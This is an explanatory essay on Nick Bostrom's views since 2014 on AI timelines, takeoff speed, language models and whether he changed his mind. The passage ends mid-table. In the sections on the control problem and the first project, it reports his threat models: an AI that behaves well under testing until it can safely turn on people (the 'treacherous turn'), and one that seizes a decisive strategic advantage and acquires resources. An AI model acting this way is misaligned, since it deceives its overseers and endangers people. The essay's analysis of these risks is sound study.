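# What Nick Bostrom has said since 2019 about language models, AI timelines and takeoff speed

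## What the 2014 book said about timing, takeoff and the first superintelligence

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who in 2014 directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a University of Oxford centre that studied threats to human survival. In *Superintelligence*, published that year, Bostrom (2014) argued that once machines match people in general intelligence, they could quickly become far more intelligent than people. He also argued that the first project to build such a machine could end up deciding the world's future, and that its builders would have to get the machine's goals right at the first attempt. He has returned to these ideas many times since 2019, in interviews, talks and papers, and his readers disagree about whether he has changed his mind. The book was more hedged than most summaries suggest. "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", he wrote in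 the preface, and he added in an endnote that he didn't know which ones.

Bostrom used *superintelligence* to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", so a chess program that no human can beat does not count. A *timeline* is an estimate of when AI will reach a given level, most usefully expressed as a probability for each date. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level general AI to superintelligence. A *discontinuity* is a jump in capability well above what the earlier trend would predict. Bostrom took care to distinguish timelines from takeoff, which people often conflate. Someone can believe that human-level AI is a century away and that superintelligence will follow within a week of its arrival.

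### When human-level machines might arrive

Bostrom wrote in the book's preface that he was not arguing that a big breakthrough in AI was close, or that anyone could predict precisely when one would happen. He thought it "somewhat likely" that one would come sometime this century. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, complained that opinion writers kept rebutting Bostrom by pointing to the limits of AI at the time, as though he had said that dangerous machines were close.

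For numbers, Bostrom relied on a survey he had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes it in full. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to four groups, and 170 of the 549 people replied. They avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence", which they thought would provoke resistance, and asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and picked the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that such a machine would exist, or ticked "never". The table gives the median answers.

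| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

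People usually quote the bottom row, and Bostrom printed the same figures in the book. The 2040 date for even odds depends a good deal on researchers from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies and were already committed to pursuing general AI directly. The other three groups put the even-odds date between 2048 and 2050. The averages also leave out everyone who answered "never", as 28 people did for the 90% question, and counting them could only move the 90% date later. The mean answers were much later than the medians (2081 for even odds) because a few respondents chose very distant years.

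The people who answered the questionnaire may have differed from those who didn't. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to take part and told the organisers that the questionnaire was biased. Müller and Bostrom emailed 28 people who had not answered to press them for a reply, and got three. Those replies gave no sign that the majority who never answered expected later dates, but three are too few to settle much. Müller and Bostrom said they were gauging perception, not making well-founded predictions.

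When asked which research approaches might contribute most, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science, 40% artificial neural networks and 36% large datasets. About a third chose methods that were completely unknown at the time.

Bostrom thought the survey's medians put too little probability on late arrival, with only a 10% chance that such machines would still not exist by 2075, or even by 2100. He gave no median of his own. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (Bostrom 2014), an interview from a few weeks after the book's American release, he answered the question of how long we have with "Nobody knows" and asked people to spread their probability over a wide range of dates.

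The survey also asked how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions, assuming that high-level machine intelligence already existed. The median respondent gave a 10% probability that this would happen within two years and 75% that it would happen within thirty. The most cited authors gave lower probabilities, 5% and 50%. Bostrom wrote that he put a higher probability than the respondents did on superintelligence arriving relatively soon after machines reached the human level. He also allowed more than they did for a long wait before machines reached that level.

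### Three speeds

Bostrom started the clock when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult who has the information and tools of a developed country in 2014. He stopped it at what he called strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. That is a long way to travel, which is worth remembering when reading his durations. He then sorted takeoffs by how long they last, and by what people could do in the meantime:

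- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments can negotiate treaties, train new experts, and try one approach after another.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People can apply the institutions and security systems they already have, but they have little time to build new ones. A project might also manage to keep its progress secret.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. Nobody need notice anything before it is over, and everything depends on preparations that people made beforehand.

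Bostrom's first remark on likelihood is the best remembered. He called a slow takeoff improbable and wrote on page 65 that a takeoff, if it happens, "will likely be explosive". Twelve pages later, after going through the reasons, he wrote more cautiously that a fast or medium takeoff "looks more likely" and that a slow one "cannot be excluded". He did not rank the fast case above the medium one anywhere in that discussion. "Explosive" therefore has to cover a transition of a year or two as well as one of an afternoon, and the common summary of the book as a prediction of an overnight jump leaves out the medium case.

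His own numerical examples support this, as both are moderate takeoffs by his definition. In the one simple model of an intelligence explosion that he plotted, the explosion continues for about 18 months after the machine starts contributing most of its own improvement. To show how one project might pull away from a rival, he used a takeoff of exactly one year.

He also conceded that the nearest historical parallels, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, took decades or centuries, and that the base rate for a change of this size at such a speed is zero.

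### The formula

The case for speed rests on a simple equation:

**rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort going into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. Bostrom identified three sources of optimization power: the system itself, the project that owns it, and the rest of the world. Early on, nearly all of it comes from people, who will probably add more researchers and computers as the system starts to look promising. Past a point that he called the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system, and every gain in its ability adds to the effort going into the next gain, a process called recursive self-improvement.

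Three cases show how much the assumptions matter. In each, intelligence (*I*) starts at 1, and the unit of time is chosen to make its initial growth rate 1.

| Who supplies the effort | Recalcitrance | Equation | *I* doubles at | *I* quadruples at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, at a constant level | Constant | dI/dt = 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The system | Constant | dI/dt = I | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| The system | Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = I² | 0.5 | 0.75 |

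In the first case, intelligence grows linearly, I = 1 + t, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. In the second, it grows exponentially, I = eᵗ, and doubles every 0.69 units of time for as long as the assumptions hold. In the third, I = 1/(1 − t). Each doubling takes half as long as the last (0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on), and these intervals add up to 1, so the curve goes to infinity at t = 1. No real machine would do that, and Bostrom noted that the assumptions must fail as a system nears the physical limits of information processing. The third case still shows that, well before any such limit, most of the growth can happen in a small fraction of the total time.

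The plotted example gives a timeline for something close to the third case. Bostrom assumed that outside effort alone had been doubling the system's capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software, and that recalcitrance fell as 1/I. At the crossover, the system contributes as much effort as everybody else combined. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capacity has grown a thousandfold just under 18 months after the crossover.

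Someone who saw only an exponential growth curve could not tell whether an intelligence explosion was under way. Before the crossover in this example, ordinary engineering produces exponential growth because people supply constant effort while recalcitrance falls. Growth is also exponential during the intelligence explosion in the second row of the table, where the machine supplies all the effort and recalcitrance stays constant.

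Self-improvement alone does not guarantee explosive growth either. Suppose the system supplies all the effort, as in the second case, but each gain makes the next one proportionally harder, so that recalcitrance rises in step with *I*. Then dI/dt = I/I = 1, and growth is linear again. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, growth slows even as the system gets better at research. Bostrom thought growth would be explosive under "a fairly wide range" of recalcitrance curves, which is probably fair, but nobody knew whether AI's curve would fall within that range.

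Bostrom acknowledged that the expression is "merely qualitative" until someone says how to quantify intelligence, design effort and recalcitrance. The only way he offered to find a system's recalcitrance was to calculate it from the other two quantities, which can be done only afterwards and so gives no forecast. Intelligence itself has no agreed unit. In an online reading group on the chapter, *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, one participant asked whether a computer twice as smart as another would compute twice as many square roots in the same time or predict the weather a fixed number of days further ahead. Growth that is explosive by the first measure could be linear by the second.

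Brundage collected other early doubts, including one about each half of the fraction. Katja Grace, a researcher who worked through the book in detail, found surprisingly little evidence that technologies improve faster when people spend more on them, which is a problem for the numerator. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought that exponentially growing complexity might limit intelligence, so that a computer could become as smart as a person, with quicker access to knowledge, but no smarter. Recalcitrance, the denominator, would then rise sharply just where Bostrom expected it to be low.

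### Why recalcitrance might be low

Bostrom expected recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, to be low partly because of what he called a hardware overhang. By the time somebody writes human-level software, he argued, there may already be enough computing power in the world to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. A system that ran on a personal computer could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. But if the first human-level machine came out of a large project that already used expensive supercomputers, and the steady fall in the price of computing had ended by then, scaling it up a thousandfold would be expensive. This possibility was among his reasons for not ruling out a slow takeoff.

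The other leftover was text. Bostrom imagined a successor to the language-processing systems of his day, such as IBM's quiz-playing Watson, that could read with a ten-year-old's understanding but at machine speed. Within a few weeks it would have mastered everything in the Library of Congress, and it would then know more than any human and think much faster. He said that reading at a ten-year-old's level was probably "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general AI. His argument assumes that the machine reaches human level before it has read the library.

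Bostrom came closest to predicting a discontinuity on page 69, where he asked the reader to suppose that human-level AI is late because "one key insight long eludes programmers". In this scenario everything else is in place, and the system performs poorly only because it lacks that insight. When somebody finds it, the AI might leap from below the human level to radically above it without stopping anywhere in between. A page earlier he had compared the search for AI to a march through dense jungle, in which a breakthrough suddenly reveals the finishing line a few steps ahead. Readers objected at the time that large projects seldom depend on one last missing piece. Bostrom had offered the scenario as a possibility, one of several situations in which recalcitrance could be extremely low, and he attached no probability to it.

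Bostrom also described how a sudden jump could happen without a breakthrough. A system might have two parts, a set of specialised techniques and a general reasoner, and always use whichever gives the better answer. While the general reasoner is weaker, improving it has no visible effect. Once it overtakes the specialised techniques, the whole system starts to improve at the reasoner's pace, even though nobody is working harder. Outsiders might also mistake steady progress for a jump because of how they picture intelligence. Following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bostrom suggested that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein looks large only to humans, and that a steadily improving machine might cross it in a month or so. Both of these jumps would be partly a matter of perception, unlike one caused by finding the missing insight.

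### The first project across the line

The speed of a takeoff affects how many projects go through it at the same time. Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies of the Cold War, including the fission bomb, the first satellites and the intercontinental missile, and estimated how far the second superpower lagged behind the first. The lags were roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. If the gaps between AI projects were similar, a fast takeoff would almost certainly be over before the runner-up began its own, and a slow one would very likely involve several projects at once. A moderate takeoff "could easily go either way".

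Bostrom wanted to know whether the leading project would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough to let it "achieve complete world domination". He gave an example of how this could happen without a fast takeoff. Two projects each need twelve months to get from the human level to strong superintelligence, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more on the steep part of the curve. One starts six months before the other, so it finishes at month twelve, three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Its six-month head start has become an overwhelming lead.

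A project with such a lead could create a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom allowed that this might be a democracy, a tyranny, one dominant AI, or even a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement. There is some reason to doubt that the leader would take the opportunity, since the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to take over the world. But Bostrom thought the restraints on human organisations might not bind a superintelligent agent. People hesitate to gamble everything on a larger prize, conspirators have to fear one another, and conquest takes lives and money while its outcome is uncertain. A unified machine need not have internal rivals, might not share the human aversion to risk, and could have technology good enough to win with little loss.

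The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the gap would open. In a remark that Brundage quotes, he described intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks through many good modules, with "no one place to improve it". If that is right, useful improvements will come from all over the world economy, and no single project can move faster than all the others combined. Hanson and Bostrom disagreed over whether AI progress comes in a few large steps that one team can own or in many small ones, and in 2014 neither had much direct evidence.

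### Why it had to work the first time

Bostrom's "control problem" includes what people now call alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. He argued that nobody would get a second try at solving it. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, in which case its goals will shape the future. Those goals could be almost anything, since high intelligence can go with nearly any final aim, and it is technically much easier to build a machine that cares only about the digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare. Even a machine that computes pi would have reason to acquire resources without limit and remove threats to itself, and humans are both a threat and a supply of atoms. Bostrom concluded that catastrophe was a plausible default outcome, though he admitted to "some loose ends".

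Engineers usually test a thing before relying on it, but Bostrom argued that a dangerous AI could pass the tests. He called this argument the *treacherous turn*. A weak AI has reason to behave well whatever its goals, because good behaviour gets it released and trusted. A hostile system has reason to show itself only when it is strong enough that opposition no longer matters. Safe and dangerous machines would therefore both be likely to have clean records in the laboratory. Bostrom imagined this going wrong in public over many years. Driverless trucks crash, critics raise the alarm, better systems crash less often, and everyone learns from real data that smarter AI is safer, which eventually stops being true.

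He therefore wrote that a control method has to be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, and that it has to succeed "in the very first system" to get there. He had two separate reasons. The first is that a mistake would be irreversible, which follows from the decisive strategic advantage. This worry weakens if several projects advance together and can check one another. The second is that tests can mislead, because a system able to plan around its examiners could behave well without being safe. This applies whether there is one leading project or many, so a slow takeoff helps less with it than with the first.

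### Claims to set beside his later remarks

These are the book's claims that are definite enough for a comparison with what Bostrom has said since:

1. Human-level machine intelligence has a sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and a larger chance of arriving very late than the surveyed experts allowed.
2. Reading with the understanding of a ten-year-old is probably about as hard as general AI itself, and a machine that managed it might still have the world's libraries left to absorb.
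3. After the human level, a takeoff lasting anywhere from minutes to years is more likely than one lasting decades or centuries.
4. If one missing insight has been holding AI back, its discovery could carry a system from below the human level to far above it in a single step.
5. Progress will tend to speed up sharply once a system does most of the work of improving itself.
6. A project that leads by some months could gain a decisive strategic advantage, even in a moderate takeoff, and use it to form a singleton.
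7. The control method must work in the very first superintelligent system, and good behaviour under test is not enough to show that it will.

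## Did he change his mind? His own account and other people's

In 2024 Bostrom published a second book about superintelligence, this one about everything going well. Interviewers have since wondered whether he still believes the first. Wright (2024), in *Life in an AI Utopia*, devoted nearly eight minutes of a recorded conversation to the question "Has Nick flipped on AI doom?" The title of a Big Technology Podcast episode, *AI’s Doomsday Philosopher Says Maybe It’ll All Be Totally Fine*, suggests that he has become more optimistic.

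Bostrom presents his current views as continuous with his earlier ones, but several journalists and commentators think he has moved from warning about AI to encouraging it. Some critics say his 2014 argument was wrong and needs more revision than he has offered.

### "A fretful optimist"

In *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, a short 2026 interview for WIRED, Levy asked Bostrom what had changed to make his new book more optimistic than the old one. Bostrom didn't name anything. He replied, "I call myself a fretful optimist," and said that his excitement about what AI could do for human life was consistent with "the real possibility of things going wrong". When Levy objected that extinction would also prevent future people from being born, Bostrom answered that he had "obviously been very concerned with that" and was now looking at a different question.

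He explains the second book in the same way. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people have developed superintelligence "safely and ethically" and asks what would then give life a point. He told Levy that the book starts from "the postulation that everything goes extremely well". Because this is an assumption, someone who gave a good outcome a one in ten chance could have written the same book.

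The hopes are also older than either book. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) said superintelligence might be "the most important invention ever made", warned that it might become "unstoppably powerful", and weighed speeding up its development against slowing it down. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), a magazine article that mostly argues that he changed his mind, quotes a passage from the 2014 book in which he wrote that if the machine revolution went well, superintelligence could almost certainly find ways to keep the people then alive young and healthy indefinitely.

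Bostrom's plainest statement that his warning still stands comes from a conversation largely about his diet and taste in music. In *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Raskin asked whether he felt lucky that his subject had become so fashionable. Bostrom said it would have been better if his worries had all turned out false. He called the big difficulties that people now seem to face with alignment "an unfortunate vindication". Raskin's page is undated, but the conversation probably took place in the months before the soccer World Cup final of July 2026. Bostrom mentions a World Cup final as still to come and speaks in the past tense of his Oxford institute, which closed in 2024.

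In a caption beside his 2014 book, on a version of his homepage that lists awards from 2025, Bostrom writes that people could have used the years since then to prepare but "mostly spent the time on the couch munching potato chips". He says it is unclear whether they can get into shape in time. He probably wouldn't promote the book this way if he had turned against it.

All these remarks, however, concern the danger in general and don't commit him to the book's claims about how quickly a takeoff would go or how many projects would be in the race. He could call the trouble with alignment a vindication and still have dropped both claims without saying so.

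### From warning to encouragement

Levy's introduction calls Bostrom's recent argument "quite a leap from his previous dark musings on AI", and Mindplex describes "a striking evolution in his thinking". Both are responding mainly to a 2026 working paper about when to launch superintelligence, which considers only the interests of people alive today. In a 2025 Futurism article, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, Al-Sibai wrote that Bostrom had "changed his tune somewhat". Al-Sibai based this on remarks such as Bostrom's comment that completely reorganising society "could be a positive thing".

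Bostrom told Levy that some arguments made by "doomers", people who expect AI to kill everyone, had "irked" him. Reversing the title of a recent book from that camp, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he said it was even more probable that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) defended him against a cruder charge of recanting, but also recalled an old question-and-answer session in which Bostrom's response on whether to build AI had been "not any time soon". Mowshowitz thought Bostrom's remarks in late 2023 showed "a substantial shift in emphasis" from that response.

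A person can change their tone, policy or forecast without changing the other two. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence turns out well, *V* the value of that outcome, and *S* the value of carrying on without it, with extinction counted as zero. Building it is worth the risk when *p* × *V* is greater than *S*. Suppose that *p* is 0.7 and *V* is 100, so that *p* × *V* is 70. Building it is then worth the risk for somebody who puts *S* at 60 but not for somebody who puts it at 80, even though they agree about how dangerous AI is.

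Most of what sounds new in Bostrom is about *S*. He stresses that the status quo is fatal too, since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something. The simplest model in the 2026 paper favours launching even when extinction is far more likely than not, so readers can't infer from its conclusion how likely he thinks extinction is. He also warns against turning the analysis directly into policy, as Mindplex acknowledges.

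He had made a related argument in November 2023, when Read (2023) interviewed him for UnHerd. He said he would like AI to arrive before any radical revolution in biotechnology. If synthetic biology comes first, then molecular nanotechnology, then AI, humanity has to survive three separate dangers. If AI comes first and goes well, it can probably handle the other two. Bostrom gave no figures, but if each stage carried a 10% risk, for illustration, the total would be 27% on the first path and 10% on the second. He conceded that people need time to prepare for AI, so hurrying could raise its own risk. On these figures, the AI-first path would remain safer unless hurrying raised AI's risk above 27%. The argument can hold even if AI is dangerous, provided that the other technologies are dangerous too and AI would be good at containing them.

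The change in tone also has a fairly ordinary explanation. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview about the 2014 book, Bostrom said one of his aims had been to draw more attention to the idea that success in AI might carry an existential risk. By the end of 2023 governments were holding summits on that risk, so another book of warnings would have added less.

Readers disagreed about whether the 2026 paper departed from Bostrom's earlier views. Mindplex reports that Beff Jezos, the best-known promoter of building AI as fast as possible, praised Bostrom for coming to support acceleration. Émile Torres, a fierce critic of Bostrom, treated the paper as typical of him, writing that it "encapsulates much of what's abhorrent" about his worldview.

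There is a strong case that Bostrom's tone has changed and a reasonable case that his views on policy have too, as he does seem to have grown more impatient with very long delays. These articles provide almost no evidence about his forecasts for AI itself.

### The complaint that he has revised too little

Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On*, from 2024, discusses Bostrom's 2014 book, not anything he said later. It first gives him some credit, counting ChatGPT as what he called an oracle, a system that answers questions, and OpenAI's customised versions, which can be linked to actions, as genies. It disputes the step from these systems to a machine with plans of its own.

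Quillette argues that programmers have to put goals into software and that running code contains nothing quite like desire or intent: "What's missing is the seeking." It says researchers mislead themselves by giving parts of their programs human names, an old complaint it takes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who mocked colleagues for calling a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". It also argues that human values depend on the ability to feel, and that nobody has shown how to produce feeling from logic gates. On this view, a language model is a "zombie librarian", very useful but not an existential threat. Quillette says a lot would have to go "consistently and infallibly wrong" for Bostrom's catastrophe to happen.

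Quillette gives part of the best reply when it concedes that Bostrom "does not need hatred or feelings", because a machine with no inner life could still destroy humanity while optimising for something else. His argument requires a system that selects actions by how well they lead to some result. A chess program does that without any desire to win. Quillette then asks how a machine without feelings could value novelty or make genuine discoveries, but the validity of a proof doesn't depend on what its author felt while writing it. Bostrom also uses "orthogonal" to mean that a machine's goals are independent of its intelligence, which leaves room for good goals as well as bad ones. Quillette takes the word to mean "at variance with" human goals.

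The point about how much has to go wrong is stronger, and Quillette should have given it more space. One version of the 2014 story has four steps: a rapid intelligence explosion, a decisive lead for the first system, goals that clash with human ones, and a failure of control. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 41% chance. At 50% each, it has a 6% chance. Anyone who comes to doubt a step should lower the total, unless disaster could happen without that step, and events since 2014 may well give grounds for doubting one or two. Still, 6% is a very high probability for human extinction. Bostrom could also reply that safety has its own list of requirements, beginning with a method of control that works the first time.

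### What a remark is worth

The UnHerd interview is the best documented case of people reading more into Bostrom's words than he said. According to Mowshowitz, Bostrom spent about the first 80% of the recording on the dangers of AI. UnHerd titled the video "How AI Will Lead to Tyranny", although he had discussed tyranny only as a possibility. Near the end Read asked, "Do you regret that focus on risk?" He answered "Yeah, because", and explained that for decades something like 10,000 people had been building AI while about five thought about how to control it. He said there was perhaps less need to add to the concern now that others recognised the problem.

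A Twitter user, Jordan Chase-Young, posted a long transcript of this part under the words "FINALLY: AI x-risker Nick Bostrom regrets focusing on AI risk". The Daily Beast then published *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It*, whose subheading mentioned an "about-face". Further down, the article reports that Bostrom thought concern about AI was still too low.

Bostrom did say yes to the question about regret, as even Mowshowitz, who calls the tweet "highly misleading", admits. But the reasons Bostrom gave were for having concentrated on risk when hardly anyone else did. He also seems to start sentences with "Yeah" out of habit. When Read next suggested that the doomers' work was done, he said "Yeah" to that too, before telling her that there should be more concern than there was. The only forecast he plainly revised in the exchange was about public opinion. He still thought it unlikely that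 fear would grow until nobody ever built advanced AI, but less unlikely than he had a year earlier.

The edited text that Read published leaves out the question about regret and a remark about takeoff speed that Mowshowitz noted about ten minutes into the recording. It is also blunter in places. In the recording, Bostrom said that if attitudes kept shifting for several more years as they had in the past year, the world would "pretty much be there as a kind of permanent ban". In print this became "There may pretty much be a permanent ban on AI."

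His statements therefore need different handling depending on where they appear:

- In a paper he picks every word and sets out his assumptions, so it is the best evidence of what he is prepared to defend. The conclusions hold only under those assumptions, which may not be the ones he thinks most likely.
- A live answer, heard or read in full with its question, is the best guide to what he thought on a given day. He is improvising, though, and one word of agreement counts for little if the next three sentences qualify it.
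- An edited interview is reliable for the gist. It is poor evidence for exact wording, and worse for what he left unsaid, because an editor may have cut it.
- A short clip proves that he said the words. What he meant by them has to wait for the rest of the answer.
- A headline or an introduction is somebody else's writing. Levy's introduction has him still running the Oxford institute two years after it closed. Futurism put the "dire warning" headline above a line saying that people will look back on 2025 "and shudder in horror". His sentence began "If things go well", and he was describing how much better life might become.
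- A line on his homepage is his own and presumably deliberate, but it comes without a date or an argument, and he can change it whenever he likes. When he writes there that superintelligence is "presumably not very far off", he gives a direction and no number.

An explicit statement by Bostrom that he was wrong, or that he now expects something different, is stronger evidence that he changed his mind than anything inferred from what he emphasizes. Silence is the weakest evidence, since he may not have been asked.

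The three accounts part on four points, all of them more specific than whether he is an optimist:

1. *Language models.* Bostrom may regard them as an unexpected road to the destination he described, or as a reason to redraw the map. Quillette thinks they show how far a machine can get with language while posing no such danger.
2. *Timelines.* If he now expects superintelligence sooner, that is a real change of forecast, but one that makes the old warning more urgent.
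3. *Takeoff speed.* Continuity requires him still to expect a fast or moderate takeoff. Critics would want him to give up at least the sudden jump.
4. *The single project at a decisive moment.* If he now expects several projects to advance together, he has changed more than his tone.

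## What he has said about large language models

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, three years before researchers published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. Quillette says he obviously could not have covered it. The book therefore contains no forecast about modern large language models, and the kind of machine he had in mind differs from them.

### How a language model learns

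A language model starts as a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers and initially set at random. Developers feed it text, and at each point it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training software then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error, the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was 25% and 0.69 if it was 50%. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

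The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it doesn't reliably do what people ask, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. More recently they have also relied on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a computer checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

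In 2014, Bostrom worried most about machines that have an objective and choose their actions by how well they serve it. In an interview quoted on O'Reilly's *Nick Bostrom*, he described the danger as an AI "very competently pursuing an objective that differs from what we really want". A language model in its first stage of training has no such objective. Training scores it on how well it predicts words that somebody has already written, and its predictions can't change those words. It may still learn a lot about pursuing goals, because people who write usually want something, and it is hard to predict a negotiator's next email without some grasp of what the negotiator wants. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for getting results, which brings it closer to the machines Bostrom worried about in 2014.

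### What the book did and did not foresee

Bostrom foresaw that the world's stock of text would matter, but he expected a machine to reach roughly human understanding before reading the world's libraries. Instead, developers trained networks on a large part of the written record while the networks could barely reason, and much of the networks' ability came from that training.

His claim that reading like a ten-year-old is probably about as hard as building general AI has held up less well. By 2023 GPT-4 could answer comprehension questions that most ten-year-olds could not, yet in 2024 Bostrom described language models as having come before fully general AI. He could defend the old claim by arguing that the models don't really understand what they read, but most of his later remarks suggest otherwise.

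In *Philosophy and AI*, a podcast from April 2024, Bostrom told Bullas that as a teenager he had a library copy of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, an early work on neural networks, with him while he waited at the Swedish army's conscription centre. He already thought such networks looked like a path to understanding human cognition and eventually to building artificial minds.

### 2020: a conversation without them

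Fridman interviewed Bostrom just before the coronavirus pandemic for the podcast episode *Nick Bostrom*. They talked at length about the simulation argument and then about superintelligence, but they did not mention language models. The AI systems they discussed were the chess computer Deep Blue, DeepMind's game-playing AlphaZero, Google's search engine and the recommender systems of social media. OpenAI had released the full version of GPT-2 a few months earlier, in November 2019, and GPT-3 followed a few months after the interview.

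Fridman never asked about language models, so little can be inferred about Bostrom's view of them from the fact that he didn't mention them. It does suggest that neither man yet saw them as the obvious example of progress. Bostrom described the AI of the day as "superhuman in some limited domain and then radically subhuman in all other domains". A search engine was far better than any person at finding text that matched a string of words, but could do almost nothing else. He agreed with Fridman that AlphaZero seemed more intelligent than Deep Blue because it could learn several games instead of following a program written for one. He said that systems with a still more general ability to learn might strike people as "actually starting to get smart".

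When Fridman asked how a purely digital system could threaten anyone, Bostrom said that the ability to type text on a screen would be "ample". Chatbots now have that ability. Bostrom didn't elaborate, but a system that can write can presumably persuade people, give them instructions and produce software.

The other came up while they were discussing whether someone could fake a conscious companion in virtual reality. Bostrom said that a brief exchange is easy to fake, since a recording can say hello, but that open-ended questions from many angles are much harder because nobody can prepare an answer to all of them. He thought creating a conscious mind might be the only way to get convincing answers to everything, though he called this "to some extent an open question". Within three years, millions of people were having open-ended conversations with ChatGPT, so anyone who took his suggestion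 seriously in 2020 had a reason to wonder whether it was conscious.

### 2023: new abilities and a "spike in performance"

By his UnHerd interview in late 2023, language models were central to what he said about AI. He told Read that technical progress accounted for most of the change in public opinion over the previous six to twelve months. People had, in effect, "seen for themselves" how much the technology improved from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He also expected models well short of superintelligence to cause problems, including persuasion bots and artificial companions that people might find addictive.

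When asked how close AI was to escaping human control, Bostrom said there was no obvious barrier to its happening within a year or two, though he didn't call that the most likely outcome. He said nobody knew what scaling GPT-4 up to GPT-5 would do, but scaling GPT-3 up to GPT-4 had "unlocked new abilities". He then made his main claim about how the models improve, describing a process he called grokking. At first, he said, an AI improves slowly on a hard task by memorising more and more instances of it. With a big enough network or enough training examples, it eventually grasps the underlying principle, and its performance shoots up.

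Researchers have studied grokking closely, and the original experiments are a good test of the argument.

### The grokking experiments

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic. One task was division modulo 97, in which numbers run from 0 to 96 and then wrap round, as hours do on a clock. For example, 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. The researchers represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could not use any knowledge of quantities. They trained it on half of the table's 9,312 entries and tested it on the rest.

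Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all the training examples right. It was still close to useless on examples it had not seen, and showed little improvement on them before about 100,000 steps. Its accuracy on these then rose too, and was nearly perfect by close to a million steps. Anyone who had stopped training at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

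Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) later examined what happens inside a network before its test results improve. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out the method it had learned. It represented numbers as angles and added them by rotating around a circle, which automatically handles the wrap-around at 113. The network memorised the training examples in about the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually built the rotation method while its test results stayed very poor. The test results jumped only after training had removed most of the memorised answers.

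This partly supports Bostrom's description. A network can move from memorising cases to using a general rule, and its test score may show almost no sign of this beforehand. But "at some point, it kind of gets it" suggests a moment of insight, whereas the general method in Nanda and colleagues' network developed gradually and only its effect on the test score was sudden.

Bostrom also described different causes. In the grokking experiments, researchers kept the number of neurons fixed and trained the network for longer on the same examples. Each generation of GPT has more neurons than the last and is trained on more examples, and the claim that these increases produce sudden new abilities comes from separate research.

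### Are sudden abilities real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. One of its main examples is arithmetic. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored near zero on a test of sums such as three-digit addition, and scores rose sharply once the model reached 13 billion parameters.

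Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharpness often comes from the scoring. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right, and earns a point only if all five are correct.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
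| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

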